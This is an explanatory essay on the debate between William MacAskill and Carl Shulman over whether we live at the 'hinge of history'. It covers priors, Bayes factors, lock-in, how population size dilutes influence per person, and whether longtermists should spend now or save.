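# Carl Shulman's objections to Will MacAskill's low prior on living at the hinge of history

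## MacAskill's argument that we are probably not at the most influential time

The hinge of history hypothesis is the claim that we are living at the most influential time ever. The phrase comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who wrote in 2011 that "We live during the hinge of history". The idea has a following in effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. Parfit, Toby Ord and Holden Karnofsky have all endorsed it, according to *Hinge of history*, a wiki entry on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site.

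On 3 September 2019 William MacAskill, an Oxford philosopher and a co-founder of the effective altruism movement, argued on the Effective Altruism Forum that we are very probably not living at the most influential time in history. He held that the probability that we are starts out tiny, and that the evidence isn't strong enough to make it large. Carl Shulman, a researcher who advises donors on existential risk (the risk of extinction or an equally permanent disaster), objected in the comments that influence per person should concentrate in early eras, and that we are plainly in one.

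The practical question between them is whether altruists who care mainly about the long-run future ("longtermists") should spend their money now or save it. At a real return of 5% a year, a fund grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years, which is a trivial delay if civilisation may last for billions of years. If the fund's return beats economic growth by one percentage point, its share of the world economy grows sevenfold over the same period. Spending now is therefore better only if today's opportunities are good enough to outweigh that growth, as they would be at a hinge of history. MacAskill did not think a low probability of living at a hinge settled the question. He wrote that even at 0.1%, it might be right to put significant resources into whatever would be best if we do live at one.

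The argument exists in several versions, with different numbers. The first is the forum post, MacAskill (2019), *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, which he corrected in March 2020. He discussed it in a January 2020 podcast, Wiblin and Harris (2020), *Will MacAskill on the moral case against ever leaving the house*. The academic version, MacAskill (2020), *Are we living at the hinge of history?*, came out in September 2020 as a working paper of Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, and in 2022 as a chapter in *Ethics and Existence*, an Oxford University Press volume on Parfit's legacy. Buck Shlegeris reopened the question in a November 2020 forum post, and Shulman and MacAskill both joined the discussion again.

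### What "influential" means here

MacAskill counts one time as more influential than another if you would rather give an extra unit of resources to a longtermist living at the first time than to one living at the second. The recipient has to spend the unit directly and cannot invest it. He suggests a megajoule of stored energy as the unit, which might take the form of grain in the past, oil today and antimatter in the future. In the working paper he calls a time's influence its "influentialness" and describes it as the expected good one can do by spending a unit of resources directly at that time, with each possible result weighted by its probability.

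This is a measure per unit of resources, and it can differ from how much happens in a period. The 20th century may have been more important overall than the 17th, but the 17th had about a fifth as many people, so a single altruist might have been able to do more in it. In the interview with Wiblin and Harris, MacAskill admitted that he had conflated the intuitive idea that most of what will ever matter gets settled in some short period with the narrower idea of when an extra unit of resources does the most good. The narrower idea is the one that bears on spending and saving.

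Influentialness also depends on what people at the time know. If a hunter-gatherer could have changed the whole course of human history but had no way of finding that out, MacAskill would call that moment pivotal but not influential, because nobody alive could have turned resources into expected good. He illustrates the importance of knowledge with a calculation. If you have a 60% chance of making the right decision with a unit of resources, a later person has an 80% chance, and the right decision is worth 1 and the wrong one 0, then passing the unit on is worth 0.2 more than using it yourself. Our own century could therefore be the most dangerous in history without being the most influential, if we are too confused to do much about the danger.

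MacAskill's definition of "investment" includes time spent recruiting more altruists as well as money in a fund. Mogensen (2022), replying in *The hinge of history hypothesis*, objects that this leaves the boundary between investment and direct action unclear, since MacAskill elsewhere treats shaping a society's values as something people in 1600 might have done directly. It is hard to see why winning converts to altruism should count as investment if persuading people to abandon judicial torture counts as direct action.

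### Two views that put the hinge now

The Time of Perils view, whose name comes from the astronomer Carl Sagan, is that humanity has gained the power to destroy itself before gaining the wisdom not to, and that the danger will fall to a low level once people are wise enough or have spread to other planets. MacAskill points out that high risk makes the present a hinge only if the risk later falls, since otherwise there is no vast future to protect, and only if people today are unusually able to reduce it.

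On the Value Lock-in view, a coming technology will let whoever controls it fix their values for the rest of history. In the best-known version, which MacAskill associates with Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an artificial intelligence improves itself until it far exceeds humanity, and its goals or its controllers' goals then determine what happens to the accessible universe. MacAskill credits Shulman with a more general version, in which the pivotal moment comes when one generation learns to engineer the motivations of the next through AI, genetic engineering or advanced brainwashing.

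MacAskill thought many of the longtermists he knew gave the hypothesis more than a 30% chance. He set the threshold for "significant" credence at 10% and argued that even a 10% credence is too high.

### The prior, in three versions

A prior is the probability you give a claim before considering a body of evidence, and a posterior is the probability you give it afterwards. MacAskill made two other arguments in 2019, one from the growth of knowledge over time and one from the possibility that we live in a simulation, but his conclusion depends mostly on the prior. Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made the same point in the comments and agreed that if the prior were right, the evidence probably couldn't overcome it.

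In the first version of the argument, from the 2019 post, MacAskill took a trillion years as the outer limit for civilisation, since that is roughly when the last stars form, and gave civilisation a 0.01% chance of lasting that long. That chance alone contributes an expected hundred million years, or one million centuries. If every century is equally likely to be the most influential, the prior for ours is 1 in 1,000,000. MacAskill thought this too low in one respect, because later centuries have fewer people after them to affect. So he tried spreading the probability over only the first tenth of the history, which gives 1 in 100,000. He also said he didn't know what the right prior was.

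William Kiely, a commenter, found a mistake in this calculation. MacAskill divided one by the average length of the future, but he should have divided one by each possible length and then averaged the results. In one of Kiely's examples, civilisation has a 10% chance of ending this century and otherwise lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The average length is about 900 centuries, so MacAskill's method gives about 0.11%. But in the 10% of cases where this century is the last, it is also the most influential of those remaining, so the correct figure is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000, or about 10.1%. Mogensen later stated the general point that, if N is the unknown size of the future, the prior is the expected value of 1/N, not 1 divided by the expected value of N. Short futures largely determine the correct prior, whereas MacAskill's calculation gives most weight to long ones.

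MacAskill replied "I think I messed up this bit", and in March 2020 he added a correction to the post. Under the corrected prior, if civilisation lasts for n centuries, the probability that ours is the most influential is 1/n. He also narrowed the question to whether we are both at the most influential time and facing an enormous future.

MacAskill derives the 1/n from the self-sampling assumption, a rule from anthropic reasoning, which studies how to reason from the fact of one's own existence and position. Under this rule, you reason within each possible world as if you were a randomly chosen person in it. If a world contains n people and m of them have some property, your prior for being one of the m is therefore m/n. For example, MacAskill's prior for being among the 100 funniest people in Scotland is 100 in 5.4 million. Philosophers disagree about whether to add a rule that favours worlds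 with more people, but this doesn't affect the 1/n, because the number of people in the world is already given.

The rule selects a random person rather than a random century, so a prior of 1/n for each century holds only if all centuries have the same population. In the published version, MacAskill applies the argument to people instead of centuries, and the reason he gives is practical. A farmer in the Central African Republic cannot use today's best opportunities, however influential the period, so influence depends on who holds the resources as well as when. The hypothesis becomes that we are among the most influential people ever, say the top million, out of an astronomical number.

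The prior becomes much smaller with larger estimates of the future population. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, which at a billion people per century makes ten thousand trillion people. If people settled 0.1% of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars at the same density, the total would be 10^24. A million out of 10^24 is 1 in 10^18, which MacAskill compares to dealing a royal flush three times in a row. Even with only a hundred trillion people to come, the prior is 1 in 100 million.

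Mogensen thinks MacAskill changes the subject by assuming that the future will be vast. For Parfit, the hinge is a time when survival is in doubt, but on MacAskill's wording, anyone who knew we were at the hinge would know that humanity survives and would have no reason to worry about extinction this century. Mogensen calculates that if we drop the assumption and give a 10% chance that the present generation is the last, the prior for our being among the million most influential people yet to come rises by at least thirteen orders of magnitude. Kiely had made a related point in 2019. MacAskill had defended restricting the argument to vast futures on the ground that only big futures matter for what longtermists should do, and Kiely replied that people in a world that ends early may have had the power to give it a big future.

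Both objections are right about the unconditional prior, but they weaken MacAskill's argument less than they may seem to. Someone who thinks there is a 30% chance that we live at the hinge, and an even chance that humanity would then survive to have a vast future, must give a 15% probability to MacAskill's conjunction, that we live at the hinge and humanity has a vast future. The prior for that conjunction is still minute. Only someone who is nearly certain of doom avoids this problem. MacAskill makes much the same point about Parfit, and doubts that Parfit was that pessimistic.

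### Unlikely and fishy

You can reasonably believe something that had a low prior. If you shuffle a deck of cards and deal it out face up, the chance of getting that exact sequence is 1 in 52!, or about 1 in 10^68, yet you should believe what you see. But if the cards come out in perfect order, with the two to the ace of clubs, then the two to the ace of diamonds, and so on, you should conclude that nobody shuffled the deck, even though a proper shuffle is equally likely to produce either sequence.

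The difference is that an unshuffled deck would also explain the perfect order. Even if you had put the chance of an unshuffled deck at one in a million, that is far higher than the one in 10^68 chance of getting that order from a shuffled deck. The random-looking sequence has no comparable alternative explanation. MacAskill calls a claim "fishy" when it is improbable and another hypothesis, itself not wildly improbable, would explain why it seems true.

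MacAskill thinks the claim that we live at the hinge of history is fishy, and that we may have reached it by reasoning badly. If an argument concluded that we live in the 1,047th most influential century, we would have no special reason to distrust it, but we do when it concludes that we live in the most influential one. People see the events around them more vividly than those of the distant past or future, and those who want the world to take extinction more seriously have a motive to find the risk high. People have also often misjudged new technology, and the 2019 post mentions alarm over trains and bicycles. In the chapter, MacAskill adds Li Si, who told the king of Qin that his chance to unify China was "the one moment in 10,000 ages", though Qin did go on to unify China. The track record is suggestive at best without a proper study of how often people overreact and how often they underreact.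 MacAskill conceded in a footnote that his technology cases were only anecdotes and that he would like to see such a study.

### How much evidence it would take

A Bayes factor is how many times more likely the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. It multiplies the prior odds. (A footnote in the published version gives a ratio of posterior probabilities instead, which is the same thing only when the prior odds are even, but MacAskill's arithmetic follows the usual definition.)

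In the 2019 post, MacAskill estimates the factor for the hinge hypothesis at 100 or less. If we were at the hinge, we would almost certainly see signs of it, so the probability of the evidence given the hypothesis is about 1. If we weren't, we might see such signs anyway. He puts that probability at 0.01, which corresponds to one century in the past 10,000 years whose inhabitants would have had strong-seeming evidence of living at the hinge. He considers this conservative, given the founding of the great religions, the Reformation, the industrial revolution and the world wars. The ratio of the two probabilities is 100, which raises a prior of 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 1,000. Reaching 1 in 10 would require a factor of about 10,000.

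For comparison, a randomised controlled trial with a p-value of 0.05, the usual threshold of statistical significance, has a Bayes factor of around 3 under reasonable assumptions, and statisticians call a factor of 100 "decisive". The case for a hinge consists of informal arguments about future events, with little data and no well-understood mechanism to support them. MacAskill could not see why such arguments should be much stronger evidence than one good trial, let alone 3,000 times as strong.

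The table applies the same sum to each version of the prior.

| Claim | Assumed size of history | Prior | After a factor of 100 | Factor needed for 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ours is the most influential century (2019) | 1 million centuries | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | about 100,000 |
| The same, over the first tenth (2019) | 100,000 centuries | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000 | about 10,000 |
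| We are among the million most influential people (published) | 100 trillion people | 1 in 10^8 | 1 in 10^6 | about 10^7 |
| The same, with settlement of the galaxy (published) | 10^24 people | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 10^16 | about 10^17 |

The result is very sensitive to the inputs. The required factor rises by thirteen orders of magnitude from the second row to the last, only because the claim is different and the imagined future is bigger. The 0.01 is also a guess about what people in the past would have concluded if they had considered the question. If it were 0.0001, the factor would be 10,000, which would raise the 1 in 100,000 prior to about 9%.

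MacAskill's 2019 post listed several general features of our situation that count in favour of our living at the hinge of history. The first was that we live unusually early in human history, and earlier generations can usually shape the values and motivations of later ones. The others were today's exceptional economic and technological growth, the prospect of still faster growth before a slowdown, and the fact that everyone lives on one planet, which makes people easier to reach and easier to wipe out. He wrote that together these features should move us substantially from the prior, though not as far as 10%. He gave each feature about a line and did not discuss how far earliness alone should move us.

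## Why Shulman expects influence per person to be greatest early on

Shulman thought earliness deserved much more than a one-line mention. In his comment on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, he distinguished three reasons a unit of resources might do unusually much good in some era. The era may have a small population. It may have a real chance of lock-in, which is an event that fixes the long-run future, such as extinction or the permanent entrenchment of some values. And it may contain altruists who can foresee such an event and do something about it. Shulman argued that population and the timing of lock-in both "intensely favor earlier eras", as long as an era has some opportunity for lock-in and some people who care about the long run.

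### Larger populations dilute influence

MacAskill's post listed future moments that might turn out to be the hinge, including a final world war, the formation of a world government, and the settlement of other solar systems and then other galaxies. He thought settlement might be a good opportunity because the returns would take so long to arrive that most people would sell their claims cheaply, and the few who cared about the distant future could buy enormous influence.

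Shulman objected that these later eras would have far more people. If lock-in is about as plausible when people are settling other galaxies as when they are settling the solar system, but the intergalactic population is billions of times larger, a unit of resources has billions of times less effect on the outcome in the later era.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that an early era has 10 billion people and a 1% chance of lock-in, while a later era has 10^19 people, a billion times as many, and a 10% chance. If everyone alive has an equal say in the outcome, each early person's share of influence is 0.01/10^10, or 1 in 10^12, and each later person's is 0.1/10^19, or 1 in 10^20. The early person has a hundred million times as much influence, although lock-in is ten times less likely in the early era. Each later person would still have less influence even if lock-in were certain in the later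 era.

The assumption that everyone has an equal say is questionable. It suits a war or an auction, where what counts is how much you have compared with everyone else, but it is less suitable if a handful of people control a decisive technology. The average share of influence still falls as the population grows, but an altruist who gets close to that handful might avoid most of the dilution.

One commenter doubted that a smaller population makes a time more influential. Suppose the population shrinks by 20% every century from now on. Each person in a later century has a larger share of the world's resources, but fewer people left to affect. The two effects cancel exactly, because there are always four times as many people still to come as there are in any given century. Influence per person therefore depends on the number of lives to come divided by the number of people alive at the time.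 That ratio is enormous for us if humanity goes on to settle the galaxy, so Shulman's point still holds.

### Lock-in can happen only once

Shulman expected the chance of lock-in to depend more on the level of technology than on the date. He expected it to rise as people approach the ability to make a civilisation permanent or to end it, and then to fall, because an early lock-in rules out a later one.

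Shulman illustrated this with "a 1/1000 year chance" of lock-in. The phrase is ambiguous, but he must have meant 0.1% a year rather than 1 in 1,000 per thousand years, because he wrote that the world would "almost certainly" have reached a stable state after a million years. At 0.1% a year, the probability that the world is still open by then is 0.999^1,000,000, or about 1 in 10^434. At 1 in 1,000 per thousand years, it would be 0.999^1,000, or about 37%.

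At that rate, the chance of lock-in during the next 100 years is about 9.5%. The chance of lock-in during the century starting 10,000 years from now is only about 1 in 230,000, because the world would first have to go 10,000 years without it. Whatever one forecasts about future technology, lock-in can happen at most once, so the chances for all future years add up to no more than 1, and over a million years they average no more than one in a million per year. If the yearly chance is near 0.1% today, it must be far lower on average later. Shulman connected this with Laplace's rule of succession, under which an event becomes less likely the longer it has failed to happen. Toby Ord used the same rule in the thread to argue for a prior that declines over time.

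The very earliest people were not necessarily the most influential, however. Max Daniel, another commenter, wondered about prehistoric bottlenecks, when by some disputed estimates only about 2,000 humans were alive, or about 70 people settled North America. Each of them had a huge share of the human future, and extinction was a real danger. But Daniel then noticed that a longtermist in such a band would have helped to hunt bison like everyone else, so putting a unit of resources in a longtermist's hands rather than someone else's would have changed nothing.

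Pre-emption and population are reasons to expect influence per person to peak in the first era when lock-in is feasible and somebody is trying to steer it. That era may not be ours, depending on how close the technology is. Shulman had sent MacAskill a passage from C. S. Lewis's *The Abolition of Man*, which MacAskill quoted in a footnote to the post. In it, one "dominant age" learns to make its descendants whatever it pleases, and every later generation lives under its control. Lewis places that age, for the sake of argument, in the hundredth century.

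### MacAskill's counterexamples

MacAskill replied that these were "powerful arguments" and that he should have included them in his post. He agreed that, other things being equal, a time with fewer people or fewer total resources is likely to be more influential. But he thought Shulman overstated the case in writing that the era of intergalactic settlement didn't seem "to be at all an option" for the most influential period.

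He gave two counterexamples. In the first, some kind of historical determinism is true and nobody can ever alter the long-run future. The most influential time is then whenever people are best at turning resources into short-run wellbeing, presumably far in the future. In the second, people can change the long-run future, but they are no better than chance at improving it until they have computers the size of solar systems. That time would be the most influential despite its vast population. Influence requires both an opportunity and the knowledge to use it, and a small population can't make up for a complete lack of either.

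The counterexamples work only if early knowledge or opportunity is almost exactly zero. By MacAskill's own reasoning, if the later population is a billion times larger, the counterexamples fail as long as early altruists are more than a billionth as effective as later ones.

Shulman answered that he was comparing the expected influence per person in different eras, not ruling out particular scenarios. A random lottery ticket may turn out to be worth tens of millions of dollars, but that doesn't make it the best investment. He thought the probability of a hinge varied between eras by at most a few orders of magnitude, while population varied by far more.

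Suppose, again with invented numbers, that you are 99% sure MacAskill's second counterexample is true, so that a unit of resources achieves nothing if used today and 1 unit of good if used in the far future. In the other 1% of cases, people today know enough, and a unit of resources achieves a billion units of good if used now and 1 if used later. The expected good is then about 10 million units now and 1 later. Resources do far more expected good today, even though there is only a 1% chance that today is the better time to use them.

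The disagreement depends partly on how the hinge is defined. If it is the time that actually offers the most influence, someone could accept everything Shulman says about expectations and still give the hypothesis a probability of 1%. If it is the time when a unit of resources does the most expected good by our own lights, which is how MacAskill defines influentialness in the working paper, then the present is easily the hinge in this example. Shulman said he was thinking in expectations because they are a better guide to action.

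The example leaves out harm. A small population magnifies the effects of mistakes as much as those of good decisions, and MacAskill suggests that if we are morally mistaken enough, even our best-intended efforts could be harmful. If people today were more likely to make the future worse than better, their larger share of influence would be a reason to pass the resources on to later generations.

### Saving for an unlikely late hinge

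MacAskill also tried to use Shulman's two factors to argue for saving. He compared them to terms in the Ramsey model, economists' standard method for discounting the future. One term can allow for the risk of pre-emption, and another for there being more and richer people later. If we are unsure how large these terms are, the scenarios where both are small matter most in the long run. In his example, a catastrophe reduces humanity to a few million people who rebuild civilisation, with nothing yet locked in. He suggested that this period would be the hinge, and that perhaps altruists should save for it.

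Shulman first answered that a nuclear war would probably destroy the savings as well. He thought saving made more sense as insurance against events that remove other altruistic funding but leave the saver's own intact, such as a large foundation going astray. He suggested leaving messages in time capsules for societies rebuilding after a collapse, and using catastrophe bonds or insurance contracts to release funds if the effective altruism movement crashed.

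His other answer concerned the form of the argument, which resembles one by the economist Martin Weitzman. Weitzman showed that if you don't know the right discount rate, you should discount the very distant future at close to the lowest rate you think possible. If the rate is equally likely to be 1% or 5% a year, a benefit 500 years away keeps about 0.7% of its value at 1% and almost none at 5%, so the 1% case accounts for nearly all of the average. Similarly, if a fund grows for long enough, its size might seem to make up for the small chance that the world is still open to influence when somebody spends it.

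This requires the payoff to keep growing as the probability shrinks, and Shulman thought it couldn't. There may be something close to a best possible future, and once you control 99% of all wealth, getting to 99.9% hardly improves your chance of bringing it about. Suppose spending a fund today would raise the chance of that future by one percentage point. Then no scenario with a probability below 1% can be worth more, however large the fund has become, because even complete control could only raise the chance from 0 to 100%. Shulman added that governments would probably impose new taxes on a foundation that owned half the world's wealth.

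The reply is decisive against waiting a million years if the yearly chance of lock-in is 0.1%. It has little force against waiting 200 years, because there is an 82% chance that lock-in would not yet have happened, and a fund earning 5% a year would have grown about 17,000-fold. Shulman separated the question of which century has the most influence per unit of resources from how much to save for each.

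### Footnote 41 of the published version

In the published chapter, MacAskill mentions pre-emption only in a footnote, where he explains why he won't discuss it. His reason depends on a model from the economist Philip Trammell's *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (2020), which studies how donors should divide their spending between present and future projects. On MacAskill's account of the basic model, the good a donor does at a given time depends on how much the donor spends, how quickly the returns diminish, and a scale factor for the opportunities available at that time. MacAskill identifies influentialness with the scale factor. The risk of extinction or lock-in goes into a separate discount rate, δ, so he doesn't count it as part of influentialness.

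The relocation is harmless for the decision to spend or save, because pre-emption still counts in favour of spending sooner. A forum post, *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate*, gives a formula, credited to Trammell, for the fraction of a fund to spend each year: (rη − r + δ)/η, where r is the interest rate, δ is the discount rate and η measures how quickly returns diminish. When η is 1, the fraction equals δ. A donor whose only reason to discount is the chance of lock-in should then spend 0.1% of the fund a year if that chance is 0.1% a year, and 2% if it is 2%.

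However, relocating pre-emption affects the claim that MacAskill is assessing. He asked whether we are at the most influential time because the answer bears on whether to spend now. If influentialness leaves out pre-emption, the present could be the best time to spend because of pre-emption, yet not be the most influential time. Ben Snodin, in *Some initial thoughts on “Are We Living At The Hinge Of History”?*, called it "pretty weird" to neglect the point because of where one model puts it, when the chapter barely uses that model elsewhere.

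The relocation also fits MacAskill's definitions poorly. After extinction, nobody is left to receive the resources, so a discount for that possibility seems natural. After a lock-in of values, people and resources still exist, but the opportunity to change the long-run future is gone, and the scale factor is supposed to measure opportunities. In 2019, MacAskill himself listed the chance of having been pre-empted among the things that lower a time's influence. A commenter on *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* raised the same difficulty more generally, saying that apart from pure time preference, the factors in the discount rate all seem to concern how effectively money can produce value.

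The same footnote discusses how people can affect the future but not the past, so those who live earlier have more lives ahead of them. MacAskill accepts this as "clearly true" but thinks it makes little difference, because the first person who ever lives has only twice as many lives ahead as the median person. His arithmetic is right, since in a history of 10^24 people, the first has about 10^24 lives ahead and the median person has half that.

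But Shulman's population factor concerns how many people share the influence at a given time. Suppose 10 billion people are alive near the start of that history and 10^19 at the midpoint. Each person alive at the start then has 10^14 lives still to come, compared with 50,000 for each person alive at the midpoint, a ratio of two billion. A factor of two arises because twice as many lives lie ahead at the start, and the remaining factor of a billion arises because a billion times fewer people share the influence then. MacAskill's footnote addresses only the factor of two. He discusses the share of resources elsewhere in the chapter, as part of an argument about living on a single planet, and says that it calls for a major update.

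## Whether being early changes the prior or counts as evidence

If influence concentrates early, someone who lives early should expect more of it than a random person from the whole of history. You can account for this by choosing a prior that favours early times. Or you can start from MacAskill's uniform prior, which gives every century or person in a history of known length the same chance, and treat our earliness as evidence. Both methods give the same answer if done correctly. Much of the debate was about how large that answer is and whether MacAskill's tiny prior affects it.

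### Ord's declining prior

In the comments on *Are we living at the most influential time in history?*, Toby Ord argued that when a range has no clear end, the prior should decrease with distance. MacAskill had picked an end point and spread the probability evenly up to it. Ord instead used Laplace's rule, which assumes that a pivotal event such as lock-in has the same chance of happening in every century, and that every value of that chance from 0 to 1 is equally likely. After n centuries without the event, the chance that it happens in the next one is 1/(n + 2). *Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries, so the chance for ours is about 1 in 2,000. A variant that gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 makes it 1 in 4,000.

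Ord then counted history in people instead of years. He estimated that about a twentieth of everyone who has ever lived is alive now, which raises the chance for this century to about 5%, or 2.5% on the variant. He thought the evidence could easily raise that above 10%. He claimed that MacAskill's conclusion depended on rejecting priors like his, though he didn't claim that his was the only reasonable one.

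MacAskill raised several objections to Laplace's rule. It would give the first person who ever lived a 50% chance of being the strongest person ever, even if that person knew that billions would follow. If there will be exactly three people, it gives them chances of 1/2, 1/6 and 1/12 of being the most influential. These add up to only 3/4, but they should add up to 1 because somebody has to be the most influential. The answer also depends on whether you start counting from, say, the industrial revolution or the origin of mammals. And the rule gives the same probability to a lock-in of Kantian values, of fascist values and of any others you can name, so by listing enough of them you could conclude that some lock-in this century is almost certain.

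Ord replied that he would use the rule only if nobody knows how large the population will be, or if an early event rules out later ones. These conditions answer the objection about the strongest person and account for the missing quarter, which is the chance that lock-in never happens. The start date matters less if you count people, because few lived in early times. For the list of values, he suggested first judging how long each kind of lock-in would take to become as likely as not, then using Laplace's rule only to adjust for the time that has passed. But Ord's 5% is the probability of a pivotal event, and a century could contain one that nobody alive can influence.

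A worse problem is that, if you count in centuries, Ord's prior gives humanity only a 1 in 2,001 chance of getting this far without a pivotal event. Suppose you had begun with even odds between this prior and a rival prior under which such events are extremely rare. After 2,000 centuries without one, you should give Ord's prior a weight of only about 1 in 2,000, and the chance of the event this century falls to about 1 in 4 million. If you count in blocks of people the size of today's population, that chance is about 1 in 480. Ord conceded that mixing the priors in this way would "lessen or eliminate" the effect he had claimed.

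The figures of 5% and 2.5% are therefore fragile. Ord's more general claim, that the prior should decline over time, doesn't depend on them. MacAskill was sympathetic to a model in which early people are more likely to be influential, but he thought Ord's prior declined too steeply.

### Firsts and mosts

In a follow-up, a commenter who was probably Shulman proposed testing the priors against history. MacAskill's approach would have assigned far too low a probability to life reaching the Moon within humanity's first million years, or to the first 10,000 years of agriculture leading to the modern world. If civilisation might last a trillion years, a uniform prior gives a Moon landing that early a one-in-a-million chance. The commenter called such cases "extreme evidence for a less dogmatic prior".

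One commenter pointed out that Ord's kind of prior does badly on the same cases, because it would have led us to expect these events much sooner. The commenter also distinguished the first time something happens from the time it peaks. The first year in which someone is named Steve probably comes early in history, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time, and MacAskill's claim is about the most influential time. Another commenter, evidently MacAskill, replied that we can learn little from these events unless we know they mattered more than future events will, which is the point in dispute.

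The distinction is sound, but lock-in is a first, since it can happen only once, and it leaves later people with little to influence. If the hinge is the period just before lock-in, the record of early firsts is relevant to when the hinge comes. If influence depends mainly on something that accumulates, such as knowledge, the hinge is more like the year with the most Steves. So the Moon landing example will mostly persuade people who already accept Shulman's argument about pre-emption.

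### What is surprising is that we are early

When Buck Shlegeris reopened the debate in November 2020, he credited Shulman, among others, with suggesting some of his main arguments. He agreed with MacAskill that our apparent position is odd but disagreed about why. If the future is long, it is surprising that we live so near the start, but given that we do, it isn't very surprising that our time would be influential. If about 10% of everyone born so far is alive today, being in the most influential generation is only ten times as improbable as being among the first 100 billion people. So anyone who demands extraordinary evidence that we are at the hinge should demand almost as much evidence that we are early.

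We do seem to have that much evidence of being early, since everyone we know of lives on one planet. Shlegeris also gave reasons to expect early times to be influential, whether or not we live in one. A volcanic eruption can wipe out a small population, but people spread across the universe would mostly be too far apart for one disaster to reach them all. Dangerous technologies may also arrive before the technologies that protect against them, so a civilisation that survives until the protective ones arrive may last a very long time.

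Shlegeris thought that someone who refuses to believe we are in an exceptional position should conclude that we aren't really early, and that either the future is short, we live in a simulation, or we are badly confused. The future would be short if later centuries were about as dangerous as this one. At a 0.1% risk of extinction per century, which Shlegeris thought nuclear weapons alone might pose, humanity has a 37% chance of lasting 100,000 years but only about a 1 in 22,000 chance of lasting a million years.

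MacAskill answered that, under his prior, the risk might be higher now than later but also harder to reduce, or people in the future might have other ways to affect just as much value. He also denied ignoring earliness, explaining that he starts with a prior about how influential he is likely to be, then updates "dramatically" when he finds himself in the early 21st century.

Shlegeris added that a low prior on our being exceptional also counts against the value of saving. Money invested early has the longest time to grow, so if very long-term saving works, an early saver can do far more good than almost anyone else who will ever live. MacAskill replied that savers need only believe that saving now is better than spending now, not that now is the best time in history to save. That is right, but an early saver would still have exceptional influence, so the low prior alone is not a reason to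 save rather than spend.

### A century or a person

One commenter on Shlegeris's post tried to find a compromise by assuming a 10% chance that the most influential person of all time lives before humanity leaves Earth. If about 100 billion people will have lived by then, each has a 1 in a trillion chance of being that person, which still seems very low.

Shulman replied that the question was whether our century has the most influence per person, not whether a particular individual does. About 7.8 billion of the roughly 100 billion people born so far are alive now, or about 1 in 13. (His comment mistakenly gives the number alive as 78 billion.) The commenter's 10% then gives a chance of about 0.8% that the most influential person is alive today. The two answers differ by a factor of 7.8 billion, the number of people alive. Shulman thought the 10% was too low, so his own answer would be higher.

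The 1 in 13 is our share of the people who have lived so far. To get the probability that we live at the hinge, you have to multiply it by the chance that the hinge falls among those people. Using 1 in 13 also assumes that a hunter-gatherer was as likely to be at the hinge as someone alive today. If lock-in requires advanced technology, that overstates the hunter-gatherer's chance, and our share of the probability should be larger.

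### The tiny numbers cancel

A commenter named Lukas showed that it makes no difference whether earliness goes into the prior or counts as evidence. He imagined a history of 10^100 people and considered the 10^10 most influential and the 10^11 earliest. A randomly chosen person has a 1 in 10^90 chance of being among the most influential and a 1 in 10^89 chance of being among the earliest. MacAskill had worried that building earliness into the prior would mean giving up the self-sampling assumption, but this calculation keeps it.

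We want the probability that an early person is one of the most influential. By Bayes' theorem:

P(influential | early) = P(early | influential) × P(influential) / P(early)

= P(early | influential) × 10^−90 / 10^−89

= P(early | influential) / 10

The tiny numbers cancel, so an early person's chance of being among the most influential is one tenth of the chance that a most influential person is among the earliest. If a most influential person has a 10% chance of being among the earliest, an early person has a 1% chance of being among the most influential. If influence has nothing to do with when people live, those chances are 1 in 10^89 and 1 in 10^90, and the early person's chance is the same as anyone else's.

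The answer is therefore tiny only if you are almost certain that influence doesn't concentrate early. Suppose you are 99% sure that influence is spread evenly, but give a 1% chance to a model in which half of the most influential people are among the earliest. The chance that a most influential person is early is then 0.5%, and an early person's chance of being one of them is 1 in 2,000. To reach MacAskill's published prior of 1 in 10^18, you would have to give that model a probability of about 2 in 10^17. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident about how influence changes over all of history.

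MacAskill called the analysis "exactly right", but he preferred to leave earliness out of the prior and treat it as evidence, by asking how likely the most influential people are to be early. He preferred this because it wasn't obvious to him how much earliness should count. Early people have an advantage because causation runs forwards and lock-in may come soon, but later people have more accumulated knowledge. In a footnote to his 2019 post, he had already put the probability of the hinge hypothesis at roughly 0.1% to 1%, far above any of his priors.

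### Mogensen on self-sampling

Lukas's example and MacAskill's published argument both take the number of people as given. Mogensen objects that the self-sampling assumption determines the prior only if you know that number. Nobody does, so you have to average over the possible numbers.

Suppose there is a 10% chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion people is the last. If it is, one person in 7,700 is among the million most influential people from now on. This possibility adds 0.1 × 1/7,700, or about 1 in 77,000, to the prior, however many people there would be otherwise. Shulman thought the question should be about the whole generation rather than a million of its members, in which case the same possibility adds the full 10%.

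Mogensen suggests a hypothesis in which the *expected* number of future people, rather than the actual number, is astronomical. People who fear extinction this century can accept this hypothesis, and its prior isn't tiny.

Mogensen gives two reasons why MacAskill can't save his argument by counting past people. At least 100 billion people have already lived, so the prior for being among the million most influential people ever is at most 1 in 100,000, however short the future is. First, the choice between spending and saving depends on how we compare with people in the future, since nobody can pass money back to the past. Second, MacAskill believes that we are more influential than every earlier generation, so he can't treat the low prior for that claim as a reason to reject it.

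Mogensen's objection and Lukas's calculation raise the probability for different reasons. In Mogensen's example, the probability comes from futures in which humanity soon dies out, and MacAskill can exclude those by restricting his claim to vast futures. This restriction does not answer Lukas's calculation, which already assumes a vast future.

### Why we are not bacteria

After accepting Lukas's analysis, MacAskill said he found it striking that earliness supports the hinge hypothesis much more than the familiar arguments about AI do. Someone who replied, probably Shulman, objected to describing the evidence this way. Bacteria have outnumbered humans on Earth by a factor of more than 10^24, the reply argued, so you could also call it an astonishing coincidence that we are human, or even ask why we aren't neutrinos. But it would be odd to say that being human rather than a neutrino does 10^70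 times as much as any analysis of AI to show that AI matters. We already know that we are humans in the 21st century, so the improbability cancels out before it can affect any decision.

The size of the future also gives us no reason to change our estimate of the chance of lock-in this century. Imagine two possible worlds where people eventually live in Dyson spheres, vast structures that capture a star's energy, and the spheres in one world hold twice as many people. The larger population offers more chances for influence later, but both worlds contain the same number of people in our circumstances. We have to judge the chance of lock-in directly, from what we know about AI, weapons and institutions.

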